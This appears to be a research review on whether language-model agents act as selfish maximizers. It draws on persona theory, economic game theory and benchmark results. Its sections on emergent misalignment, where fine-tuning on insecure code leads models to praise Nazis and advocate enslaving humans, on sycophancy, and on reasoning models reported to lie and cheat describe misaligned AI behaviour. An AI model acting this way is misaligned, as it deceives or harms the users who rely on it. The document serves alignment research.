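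Byrnes uses made-up numbers to suggest how much pretraining contributes. An untrained model might produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After pretraining the probability might be 0.1%, after training on feedback 1%, and after training on checkable tasks 30%. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase, but a user would notice only the rise from 0.1% to 30%. Something similar may be true of dispositions. If a pretrained model can easily produce either a generous or a ruthless character, a little further training could determine which one the user meets.

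### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, while the language model continues, as in pretraining, to produce what a given character would plausibly say. To predict the effect of training on an answer to a question, they ask what sort of person would give that answer, since the training should make the Assistant more like that person.

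Some of their evidence comes from models' internal activity, where researchers have found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant makes a model respond as if it were not an AI assistant. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find patterns that post-training reuses more easily than patterns it creates, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

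### Emergent misalignment

A better test is to train a model on something narrow and see what else changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

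The fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

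They then varied the training. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The answers were identical, so the difference must come from what they implied about whoever wrote them. Putting a flaw in a stranger's program suggests malice unless the stranger asked for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

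Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues had a model continue lists of numbers under an instruction to be evil, deleted the instruction, and trained GPT-4o on the lists, which often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Misalignment also appeared in a model that had been through no post-training, so it does not depend on earlier training to be a good assistant. The exact rate in that model is uncertain because it answered everything in code, and a line that makes a web page display "join my cult" could count as a security flaw, a hostile answer or both.

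On the persona account, these results occur because the training made a malicious character more probable. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that largely controls the effect. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and suppressing it made them less common. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. The effect varies between questions, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activity a test question produced before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned the answer would be afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning amplifies something already present in the model.

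These models behave badly, but they do not behave like asocial maximizers. An asocial maximizer harms people only where doing so serves its goal, and praising Nazis to a stranger serves no obvious goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers were still not misaligned, and a single stable utility function would be unlikely to produce that mix. Expecting a helpful assistant would also have led to bad predictions about these models.

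### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give language-model agents particular utility functions. Their main game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A self-regarding second player always defects, but a self-regarding first player may cooperate if it expects the second to reciprocate often enough.

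Before any extra training, GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did and responded little to the payoffs. In one version, a second player whose partner had cooperated could get 90 points by defecting or 45 by cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of runs, and 15% of people did. When defecting paid 80 points and cooperating paid 75, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of runs, and 50% of people did. GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate when its prompt told it that it was purely self-interested.

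Lu and colleagues wrote 400 training examples for each of two agents. Each example gave the payoffs, worked through a calculation and ended with the best move under that agent's assigned utility function. One function counted only the agent's own payoff. The other gave half its weight to a Kantian consideration, the payoff the agent would get if the other player acted the same way.

In one example for the self-interested agent, two cooperators get 81 points each and two defectors get 38 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 34. As second player, the agent defects if the first player cooperated, because 90 is more than 81. As first player, it uses the human participants' average expectation that a partner would cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection. It cooperates because its expected score is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating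 and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting.

The table shows how often people and the three versions of GPT-4o cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs. The last column comes from a trust game, which was not part of the training. In that game one player can invest money, which then grows, and the other can return part of it or keep it all.

| | Cooperates as first player | Cooperates after cooperation | Returns money in the trust game |
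|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 33% |
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| Trained to be self-interested | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Trained to be Kantian | 98% | 89% | 88% |

Training on 400 examples was enough to take one agent from almost always reciprocating to never doing so. The Kantian agent stayed cooperative but became more selective. It reciprocated in 32% of runs when cooperation paid 45 and defection paid 90, and in all runs of the other five versions of the game. Training can therefore produce either disposition, at least in the game used for training.

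Neither agent fully acquired its utility function. The self-interested agent cooperated as first player in every run, even when defecting would have paid more by its own stated expectations. Lu and colleagues suspect that this came from their training examples, in many of which cooperating was the first player's best move. The agent also returned money in 55% of trust games, although keeping it always paid more, and in the ultimatum game it rejected the most unequal offer every time, at a cost to itself. It seems to have learned how a selfish player acts in one position of one game, and only part of that carried over to other positions and games.

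The training also did not give the model a malicious character, as far as the tests could show. On a standard benchmark, the fine-tuned GPT-4o resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than the original. Lu and colleagues did not use the open-ended questions that exposed emergent misalignment, so the comparison with those results is weak. But the persona account would predict the difference, because the training prompts openly told the self-interested agent to maximize its payoff, so its selfish moves showed obedience more than bad character.

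### Flattery

Training a model on human approval can make it social without making it benevolent, because the model may give weight to people's approval without giving weight to their welfare. Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's mistaken beliefs instead of giving accurate information, is an example. A model that praises a hopeless business plan is responding to what the user wants to hear, but the user may lose their savings as a result.

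Flattery also seems to come partly from human writing. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Strengthening the sycophancy pattern made a model more sycophantic, and training data, instructions and examples in the prompt could all strengthen or weaken the pattern. Earlier work had found a similar pattern that is active when a model reads text in which people flatter one another. Models learn to imitate flatterers during pretraining, and raters who like agreement will then favour flattering responses.

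A system might even learn to please people without any of its personas having that goal. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The model might learn a simple routine that switches to whichever persona holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though no persona did, so someone who studied only the personas' motives would miss it.

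A model that flatters out of habit and one that calculates what earns approval will give the same answers while approval is at stake. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a setting where flattery earns nothing and the model can detect this.

### Does imitation supply concern for others?

Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that learns the way the brain does, thinks that watching kind people does not by itself make an agent kind. If you see Ahmed stand in a queue and walk away with ice cream, you learn how to get ice cream, but that gives you no reason to queue unless you already want ice cream or want to do what other people do. Most people want to fit in, but an agent without that desire could learn every human norm as a fact about its surroundings and use it to manipulate people. Byrnes adds that there is no culture where people are honest simply because lying has never occurred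 to them. People know how to be mean, so their kindness depends on what they want as well as on what they have seen.

Byrnes takes a different view of present language models. Pretraining makes a model produce the letters it has observed in the same context, and this doesn't depend on a wish to imitate. He accepts that models acquire human-like habits and desires along with the human-like behaviour, and that Claude seems basically nice. But he expects training on checkable tasks to erode this niceness, because it rewards success by any available means. He can cite users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors did, but his estimate of how much lasting kindness remains is rough and isn't based on measurement.

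In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), about artificial superintelligence, Byrnes traces AI competence to two sources. An AI can imitate skilled people and pick up their restraint as well, or it can search for actions that achieve a goal, without any restraint by default. Commenters objected that people also search for ways to achieve goals, restrained by social instincts, so a model might learn the search and the restraint together.

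Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asked to build new sciences. Something must determine which new ideas they keep, and he thinks it must ultimately be success at some objective. In his scenario, the influence of human text shrinks towards nothing as the models learn more. One commenter replied that developers could continue the training in good character throughout, and that a model could judge new lessons by its existing values, as people do. The thought experiment does not settle whether such training can keep enough influence as the model learns other things, and much depends on this.

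### Many motives fit the same behaviour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that good behaviour in training reveals much about what an AI will pursue later. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like red barns, but it might equally come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its trainer. All of these get the barn painted, but they lead to different behaviour once the AI becomes more capable or its surroundings change. Evolution, they say, "trained" people to reproduce, yet few people rushed to donate when sperm and egg banks offered a chance of hundreds of offspring.

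The logic is sound, since any finite set of training situations is consistent with more than one motive. But some of those motives may be much more likely than others. Marks and colleagues, who do not discuss the barn, argue that training tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A pretrained model can already portray helpful people, so post-training can more easily make it portray one than give it new and alien drives.

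Emergent misalignment partly supports both sides. Nobody would have predicted from 6,000 pieces of flawed code that a model trained on them would express a wish to enslave humanity, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the behaviour developers reward is a poor guide to what else they get. But the model resembled a familiar kind of villain, and its motives, so far as it had any, came from human stories.

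Post-training also appears to change more than what a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such messages, the version without post-training gave the preferred outcome a probability of around half. The Assistant's preferences had affected text the model wrote as the user. The effect was harmless here, but studying the Assistant character alone would not have predicted it.

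Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the work, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how present assistants behave, but less confidence that they explain all of that behaviour. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training would make goals that belong to no persona more likely. Their impression is that the persona account predicted behaviour as well as before during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training.

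## Which other models have been proposed, and what does each predict?

The alternative models each change a different part of the asocial maximizer. Some still have the agent maximize utility, but add a concern for fairness or for doing the right thing. Appropriateness theory drops maximization and has agents do what someone like them would normally do in the situation. Level-k and noisy-choice models can leave the agent entirely selfish, but limit how deeply it reasons or how reliably it picks its best option. Researchers built these models to explain people, but each also makes predictions about language-model agents, and some of those predictions are the same.

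### Inequality aversion

By the 1990s, experimental economists had results that seemed to contradict each other. People shared fairly evenly in ultimatum games, but in competitive markets they accepted very lopsided outcomes and behaved as if only money mattered. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), explained both results with one change to the standard model. They still assumed that people are rational, but added that some people dislike unequal payoffs. For two players, the formula is:

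utility = own payoff − alpha × (shortfall behind the other player) − beta × (lead over the other player)

A selfish player has an alpha and a beta of zero. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so beta is never larger than alpha. With a beta of 0.5, a player who is ahead does not mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. Fehr and Schmidt kept beta below 1 because a player with a beta of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which seems very implausible. Alpha has no upper limit. With an alpha of 4, a player who is behind will give up a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

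In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5 × beta, so cooperating is better if beta is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5 × alpha and defecting is worth 1, so defecting is always better.

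An inequality-averse player's choice therefore depends on what they expect the other player to do. With an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, a player cooperates only if they think the probability that the other will cooperate is above 6/7, or about 86%. A player who defects may dislike inequality as much as one who cooperates, but expect less cooperation from the other player.

The same preferences can also produce opposite behaviour under different rules. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from offers and rejections in ultimatum games that about 40% of people have a beta as high as 0.6. In a typical public goods game, a group of four can sustain contributions only if all four have a beta above 0.5, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so the model predicts that contributions will collapse. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of people ended up contributing nothing. When players could pay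 to punish free riders, about 80% contributed everything, because a few people who hated having less than others were enough to make the selfish players contribute. Selfish behaviour by everyone in one game is therefore poor evidence that everyone has selfish preferences.

The formula predicts behavior in the dictator game poorly. Giving away a point lowers the giver's payoff by one point and their lead by two, so a player with a beta above 0.5 should give exactly half and anyone else should give nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. They admitted that these data refute the prediction, and proposed that the dislike of being ahead grows faster than the lead itself. This change accounts for the intermediate gifts, but it makes the model more flexible and so easier to fit to any result.

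They also suggested a demanding test of the model: estimating a person's alpha and beta in one game and using them to predict what that person does in another. Experimenters who later tried this found that the model predicted average behavior better than individual behavior.

### Kantian morality

Someone can also cooperate without comparing payoffs at all, by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, turned this question into a utility function:

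utility = (1 − k) × actual payoff + k × payoff if the other player did the same

The weight k runs from 0, for a selfish player, to 1, for a player who considers only what would be best if everyone did the same. The idea takes its name from Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. The table compares the formula with inequality aversion in the prisoner's dilemma.

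| | Inequality-averse player | Kantian player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 5 − 5 × beta | 5 − 4 × k |
| Cooperate with a defector | −5 × alpha | 3 × k |
| Defect against a defector | 1 | 1 |

A Kantian player does better by cooperating with a cooperator if k is above 0.5, and by cooperating with a defector if k is above one third. So a player with a k of 0.4 would cooperate with someone they expect to defect, and defect against someone they expect to cooperate. This is because the moral reason to cooperate is the same in both cases, but cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

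These thresholds apply when players must choose a single action. If they can randomize, two Kantians with the same k always defect when k is at most 1/4 and always cooperate when k is at least 2/3. Between those values, they cooperate with a probability that rises with k and reaches 2/3 when k is 0.5.

The two formulas therefore predict different effects of trust. An inequality-averse player becomes more willing to cooperate as they grow more confident that the other player will. With these payoffs, the same confidence makes a Kantian player less willing to cooperate or has no effect. An experimenter can distinguish the formulas more simply by telling the player that the other has already defected. An inequality-averse player then always defects, but a sufficiently Kantian one still cooperates.

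A Kantian is harder to distinguish from a selfish agent that thinks it may be playing against a copy of itself. If a selfish agent follows evidential decision theory and believes the other player will do whatever it does with probability k, its expected payoff is (1 − k) times what it gets against an independent player plus k times what it gets if both do the same. This is also the Kantian formula, so either kind of agent could explain cooperation between two instances of one language model. Pairing the model with an unrelated program would help distinguish them, because it should make a selfish agent think the other player is less likely to match its choice, but should not change how moral a Kantian is.

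Alger and Weibull derived their formula from theory rather than fitting it to experiments. They asked which preferences would survive if people acted on their preferences but the preferences spread according to the payoffs those actions earned. They proved that, when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, the stable value of k equals the degree to which people tend to meet others with the same preferences. This is one half for siblings who each inherit their preferences from one parent at random. It is zero if people meet entirely at random, in which case selfishness is stable. The proof applies to preferences that spread by being successful, so it doesn't directly predict what k a developer's training would produce.

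In the dictator game, the recipient has no move, so it is unclear what "doing the same" means. Alger and Weibull solve this by letting chance decide who gets the money. The player asks what rule for giving would be best if they might end up in either role. If utility is proportional to points, a Kantian with a k below 1 gives nothing, because giving moves points around without creating any. If each extra point adds less utility than the one before, the Kantian gives something. For example, with ten points to divide and utility equal to the square root of a player's points, a player with a k of 0.5 gives 2 and one with a k of 1 gives 5. The model can therefore produce the intermediate gifts that inequality aversion failed to predict.

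A utility function can also put weight on the group's total payoff. The students who gave each token to whoever would get more from it seemed to value that total. In all of these models, the agent is still a coherent maximizer but is no longer asocial.

### Appropriateness theory

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, rejected maximization as the basic account of behaviour. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, modelled people as if each had a large language model in their brain. In their theory, a person decides what to do by answering three questions:

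1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. What would someone like me normally do here?

A maximizer asks instead what its options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value.

The answers come from predictive pattern completion, Leibo and colleagues' term for continuing a pattern in a likely way, as a language model continues a text. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. The model adds relevant memories to this observation, such as that Alice is hungry and likes apples, and then predicts what she does next, without ever assigning a value to either fruit. The prediction, that she eats the apple, becomes her action. If her memories include a friend's request to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A rule forbidding apples would probably have a stronger effect and would come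 to mind in many more situations.

Norms can enter this process explicitly or implicitly. Explicit norms are rules that someone can state and recall when needed, like an instruction in a prompt. The network learns implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, through repetition. Leibo and colleagues expect behaviour to follow the implicit norm when the two conflict, and compare this to the finding that training changes a language model's behaviour more reliably than instructions do. Consistent with this expectation, GPT-4o kept cooperating after its prompt described it as purely self-interested.

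The theory also predicts different failures. Suppose someone tells a cleaning robot to clear a room. A robot that only maximizes cleanliness will throw away a phone as readily as a sweet wrapper unless its designer penalizes this. An agent built on a language model already knows that the phone probably belongs to someone, and a user can tell it to act as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues therefore expect it to fail by losing track of its role rather than by ignoring side effects. But an asocial maximizer could also know that the phone probably belongs to someone, so the prediction depends on whether the agent acts by predicting what someone in its role would do, and whether later training has left this process in place.

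### Maximizing as a learned norm

The theory has to account for people and models that do calculate costs and benefits. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later version of the theory, treats the maximizer's three questions as a procedure that people learn to apply in certain settings. Maximizing is appropriate in some jobs. An economist may have a paper rejected if it violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager may get into trouble for making a decision without a cost-benefit analysis.

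A language model can learn the same norm from business writing. If someone prompts it with the goal of maximizing quarterly profits and asks for the most effective action, it will probably continue with a profit-maximizing strategy. The stated goal can produce this response even if the model has no lasting desire for profit.

Good results do not prove that anyone calculated, either. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. The experts did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught them so.

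On this account, seeing an agent maximize in one setting is weak evidence of what it will do in others. An asocial maximizer that cheats its partners in a business simulation should cheat them in any setting with the same payoffs. But an agent that cheats because ruthless executives in stories do may deal honestly in a simulation about neighbours sharing a well, even if the payoffs are identical. The persona selection model makes a similar prediction, because under it, too, the language model's behaviour depends on which character it is playing.

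Extended reasoning is also a learned habit in this theory. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but working through the equations gives the correct answer of 5 cents. People can also use this habit to defend a conclusion they already hold. Leibo and colleagues describe how someone with strong political loyalties might calculate correctly that data on gun control contradict their view, and then reason their way to rejecting the calculation. The theory therefore predicts that reasoning will move an agent towards whatever counts as a well-justified answer in that setting. In a prisoner's dilemma that looks like an exam question, that answer is probably defection, but the theory does not predict that more reasoning always makes an agent more selfish.

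### Can appropriateness theory be refuted?

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can explain whatever rational-choice theories explain, including the effects of incentives, and that it is preferable because it is simpler. It needs only pattern completion, whereas rational-choice theories need a maximizing mechanism and a utility function that the researcher supplies. But a theory that can explain both cooperation and defection has the same problem as the "definitional egoism" that Sen criticized, because it can describe whichever choice an agent makes as appropriate for someone like it.

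The argument from simplicity is also weaker than it looks. Inequality aversion has two adjustable parameters, alpha and beta, while a pattern-completion network may have billions, and most of the explanation lies in their values. Leibo and colleagues could fairly reply that training fixes the network's parameters before the experiment begins, whereas an economist may choose alpha and beta after seeing the results. But the claim that a language model produces continuations to which it assigns high probability is nearly true by construction, so it predicts nothing until someone can say in advance which continuations those will be.

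Experimenters can make the theory refutable by measuring appropriateness separately from behaviour. For example, they could ask people who are not playing what someone in the agent's role would normally do, then check whether the agent does it.

Experimenters could also vary the precedents an agent sees. Leibo and colleagues call an agent sensitive to convention if replacing its memories of one action with memories of another makes the second action more likely, with a larger effect the more memories are replaced. To test for this, an experimenter could show an agent in a dictator game either records of earlier players who kept everything or records of earlier players who gave half. An asocial maximizer would keep everything in both cases, because earlier players' choices don't affect its payoff. If a language model also ignored the records, this would count against appropriateness theory.

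A third possibility is to change only the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player with a beta of 0.6 who expects cooperation should cooperate until the reward for defecting rises above 7.5 points, and then defect. Appropriateness theory gives no reason to expect a switch at exactly that point. If a beta estimated from other games predicted the switch, that would be good evidence for inequality aversion.

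Existing evidence often falls short of this. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o cooperated at a high and nearly constant rate across different payoffs, which looks like rule-following. But in the version with the largest incentive to defect, the second player could either defect, getting 90 points and leaving the first player with 10, or cooperate, giving each player 45. These payoffs imply that anyone with a beta above about 0.56 would also reciprocate in that version and in all the others.

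### Limited reasoning and noisy choice

An agent may also depart from the selfish prediction because it reasons only a few steps ahead. Level-k models describe such agents. In the beauty contest game, for example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22, and so on towards 0, the Nash equilibrium. In the original experiments, people's average guess was about 37.

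*General Social Agents* (2025) describes a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of about 42 and picks 28. *CHBench* (2025), a test of language models' strategic reasoning based on both variants, defines each player's response as the one that maximizes expected payoff given their beliefs about the others. The players are therefore still maximizers, but their beliefs about the others are too simple.

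Shallow reasoning does not explain kindness. A selfish player at level 1 or above defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and keeps everything in a dictator game, because its beliefs about the other player don't affect its best choice in either game. Shallow reasoning matters more in repeated games. Suppose that level-0 players use tit for tat in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A level-1 player then cooperates until the last round and defects there, and a level-2 player, expecting this, defects in the last two rounds. Cooperation unravels back to the first round only at higher levels.

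Noisy-choice models assume that agents make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more utility. In a common version, which Lu and colleagues used, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(utility/λ), where a larger λ means more noise. For example, a selfish player with a λ of 2 cooperates by mistake 27% of the time against a cooperator, where defecting earns 2 points more, and 38% of the time against a defector, where defecting earns only 1 point more.

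Noise can explain some cooperation by selfish agents. However, a selfish agent would cooperate by mistake more often with defectors than with cooperators, whereas a reciprocator cooperates more with cooperators. When there are only two options, noise alone also can't make the worse one more likely than the better one, so a selfish agent would reciprocate cooperation at most half the time. GPT-4o reciprocated it 98% of the time, which is far too often to be explained by mistakes.

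Any of the other models can also include noise. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that noise might explain many of the choices in public goods games that inequality aversion did not predict.

### Language models as static level-k players

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether language models reason in levels as people do. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models played a beauty contest and a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member of the group. Teo ran all 360 combinations of model size, randomness, numerical precision, post-training and prompt wording.

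In the beauty contest, guesses mostly fell as the models grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, as expected if larger models reason at higher levels. But the 32-billion model chose 44.44 almost every time, which is closer to level 0 than to level 1. Since 44.44 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the model may have taken two steps of reasoning from 100 rather than from the level-0 guess.

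In the public goods game, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. When Teo told the largest model what others were contributing on average, it gave about half a token more for each extra token they gave, much as many people do. But it did not lower its contributions over the course of a game as people did.

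Teo also varied how the game would end. The post-trained version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known last round. But when the prompt announced the last round, the model nearly always contributed its usual amount. Teo concluded that the models retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then stick to it, without updating their beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end.

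"Static" describes these results well, but "level-k" describes only some of them. In this public goods game, a selfish player loses 0.6 tokens for every token it contributes, so any selfish player at level 1 or above should contribute nothing. Positive contributions require concern for others, a norm or a lot of noise. Retrieving a response that suits the type of game also closely resembles asking what sort of situation one is in, so the results support appropriateness theory at least as well.

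These results also come from one family of fairly weak models. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark defected in the last round, and suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those tested.

### Where the predictions differ

Inequality aversion, Kantian morality and appropriateness can all explain cooperation in the last round of a game. Such cooperation is therefore good evidence that the agent is not an asocial maximizer that understands the game, but it does little to show which of these three models is right.

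Renaming a game is more informative, provided that expectations about the other player cannot explain the result. People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". Fehr and Schmidt's explanation is that the friendlier name makes people expect more fairness from others. This explanation cannot work in a dictator game, where the other player has no choice to make. If a new name changes how much an agent gives there, either the agent's preferences depend on context or it is following a norm that the name brought to mind.

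Raising the stakes mainly tests whether choices are noisy. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change how the inequality-aversion, Kantian and purely selfish models rank the options in the prisoner's dilemma, but a noisy selfish player should almost stop cooperating. When Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000, GPT-4o's choices did not change. Nearly every model predicts this result, and because the money was hypothetical, GPT-4o may not have treated the stakes as higher.

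An instruction to maximize profit does not change the payoffs, so an agent with fixed preferences about those payoffs should ignore it. Appropriateness theory predicts that the instruction will change the agent's behavior substantially. A maximizer whose goal is to do what its principal asks would also change its behavior substantially, so this test cannot distinguish between these two models.

The table shows what each model predicts in a dictator game and in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. The level-k and noisy players are selfish. An asterisk marks a prediction that matches the asocial maximizer's.

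| Test | Asocial maximizer | Inequality aversion | Kantian morality | Appropriateness | Level-k (level 1 or above) | Noisy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in a dictator game | Nothing | Half if beta is above 0.5; otherwise nothing* | Some, if chance assigns the roles and each extra point matters less | Whatever is customary | Nothing* | Mostly small amounts |
| Last-round cooperation | None | Yes, if beta is above 0.4 and the agent expects cooperation | Yes, if k is above 0.5 | Yes, if it is customary | None* | Less than half the time |
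| Renaming the game | No change | More cooperation if the name raises trust; no change in giving* | No change or less cooperation if the name raises trust; no change in giving* | Change in both games | No change* | No change* |
| Higher stakes | No change | No change* | No change in cooperation* | Change only if large sums make it a different kind of situation | No change* | Fewer mistakes, so more selfish |
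| Being told to maximize profit | No change | No change* | No change* | Much more selfish | No change* | No change* |
| More reasoning | No change | No change* | No change* | Towards whatever the setting treats as good reasoning | No change here*; closer to equilibrium in games like the beauty contest | More selfish, if reasoning reduces mistakes |

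## Do language models play economic games selfishly?

Some language models play economic games almost exactly as a selfish player would, while others share and reciprocate more than people do. How a model plays depends on who trained it, which version it is and how the experimenter describes the game. Models sometimes cooperate even when it benefits nobody, so unselfish play does not always reflect concern for the other players.

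Studies usually compare language models with people. The human averages in the table come from reviews of experiments cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) and, for the dictator game, in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). In the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends.

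| | Self-regarding player | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas | 0% | 37% |
| Cooperation in the last round of prisoner's dilemmas of known length | 0% | 10–20% |
| Contribution in public goods games | Nothing | 38% of their points |
| Gift in dictator games | Nothing | 28% of the money |
| Offer in ultimatum games | The smallest possible | 40% of the money |
| Amount sent in trust games | Nothing | 50% of the money |
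| Amount returned in trust games | Nothing | 37% of the tripled sum |

Early language models mostly cooperated more than this. The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. van Duijn and colleagues describe another in which GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 played 100 rounds against opponents with various defection rates and cooperated at least as much as the typical person. Later models vary much more in how often they cooperate.

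### Similar skill, different cooperation

Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, which produced about 827,000 decisions. Each prompt gave the rules, the moves so far and the number of rounds (usually ten), and the model then chose a move. The moves had meaningless names such as J and F, which changed from game to game, so no model could cooperate just because an option was called "cooperate".

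The models had similar scores for coordinating with a partner (0.62 to 0.85) and for reasoning several steps ahead (0.54 to 0.90), but they cooperated at very different rates, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In bargaining games, the more cooperative models still demanded about as large a share as the others.

The cooperation rates are averages over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. In one of the other games, a shared resource collapses if the players together take too much, so even a selfish player may hold back. The 37% cooperation rate for people in one-shot dilemmas is therefore only a rough comparison.

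The table gives the cooperation rates of seven models, overall and in particular situations.

| | Overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
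| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Most of the 25 models reciprocated, cooperating much more often after their opponent cooperated than after it defected. Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite, cooperating 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22% after it defected. No standard strategy fits this pattern, and an opponent could exploit it by defecting.

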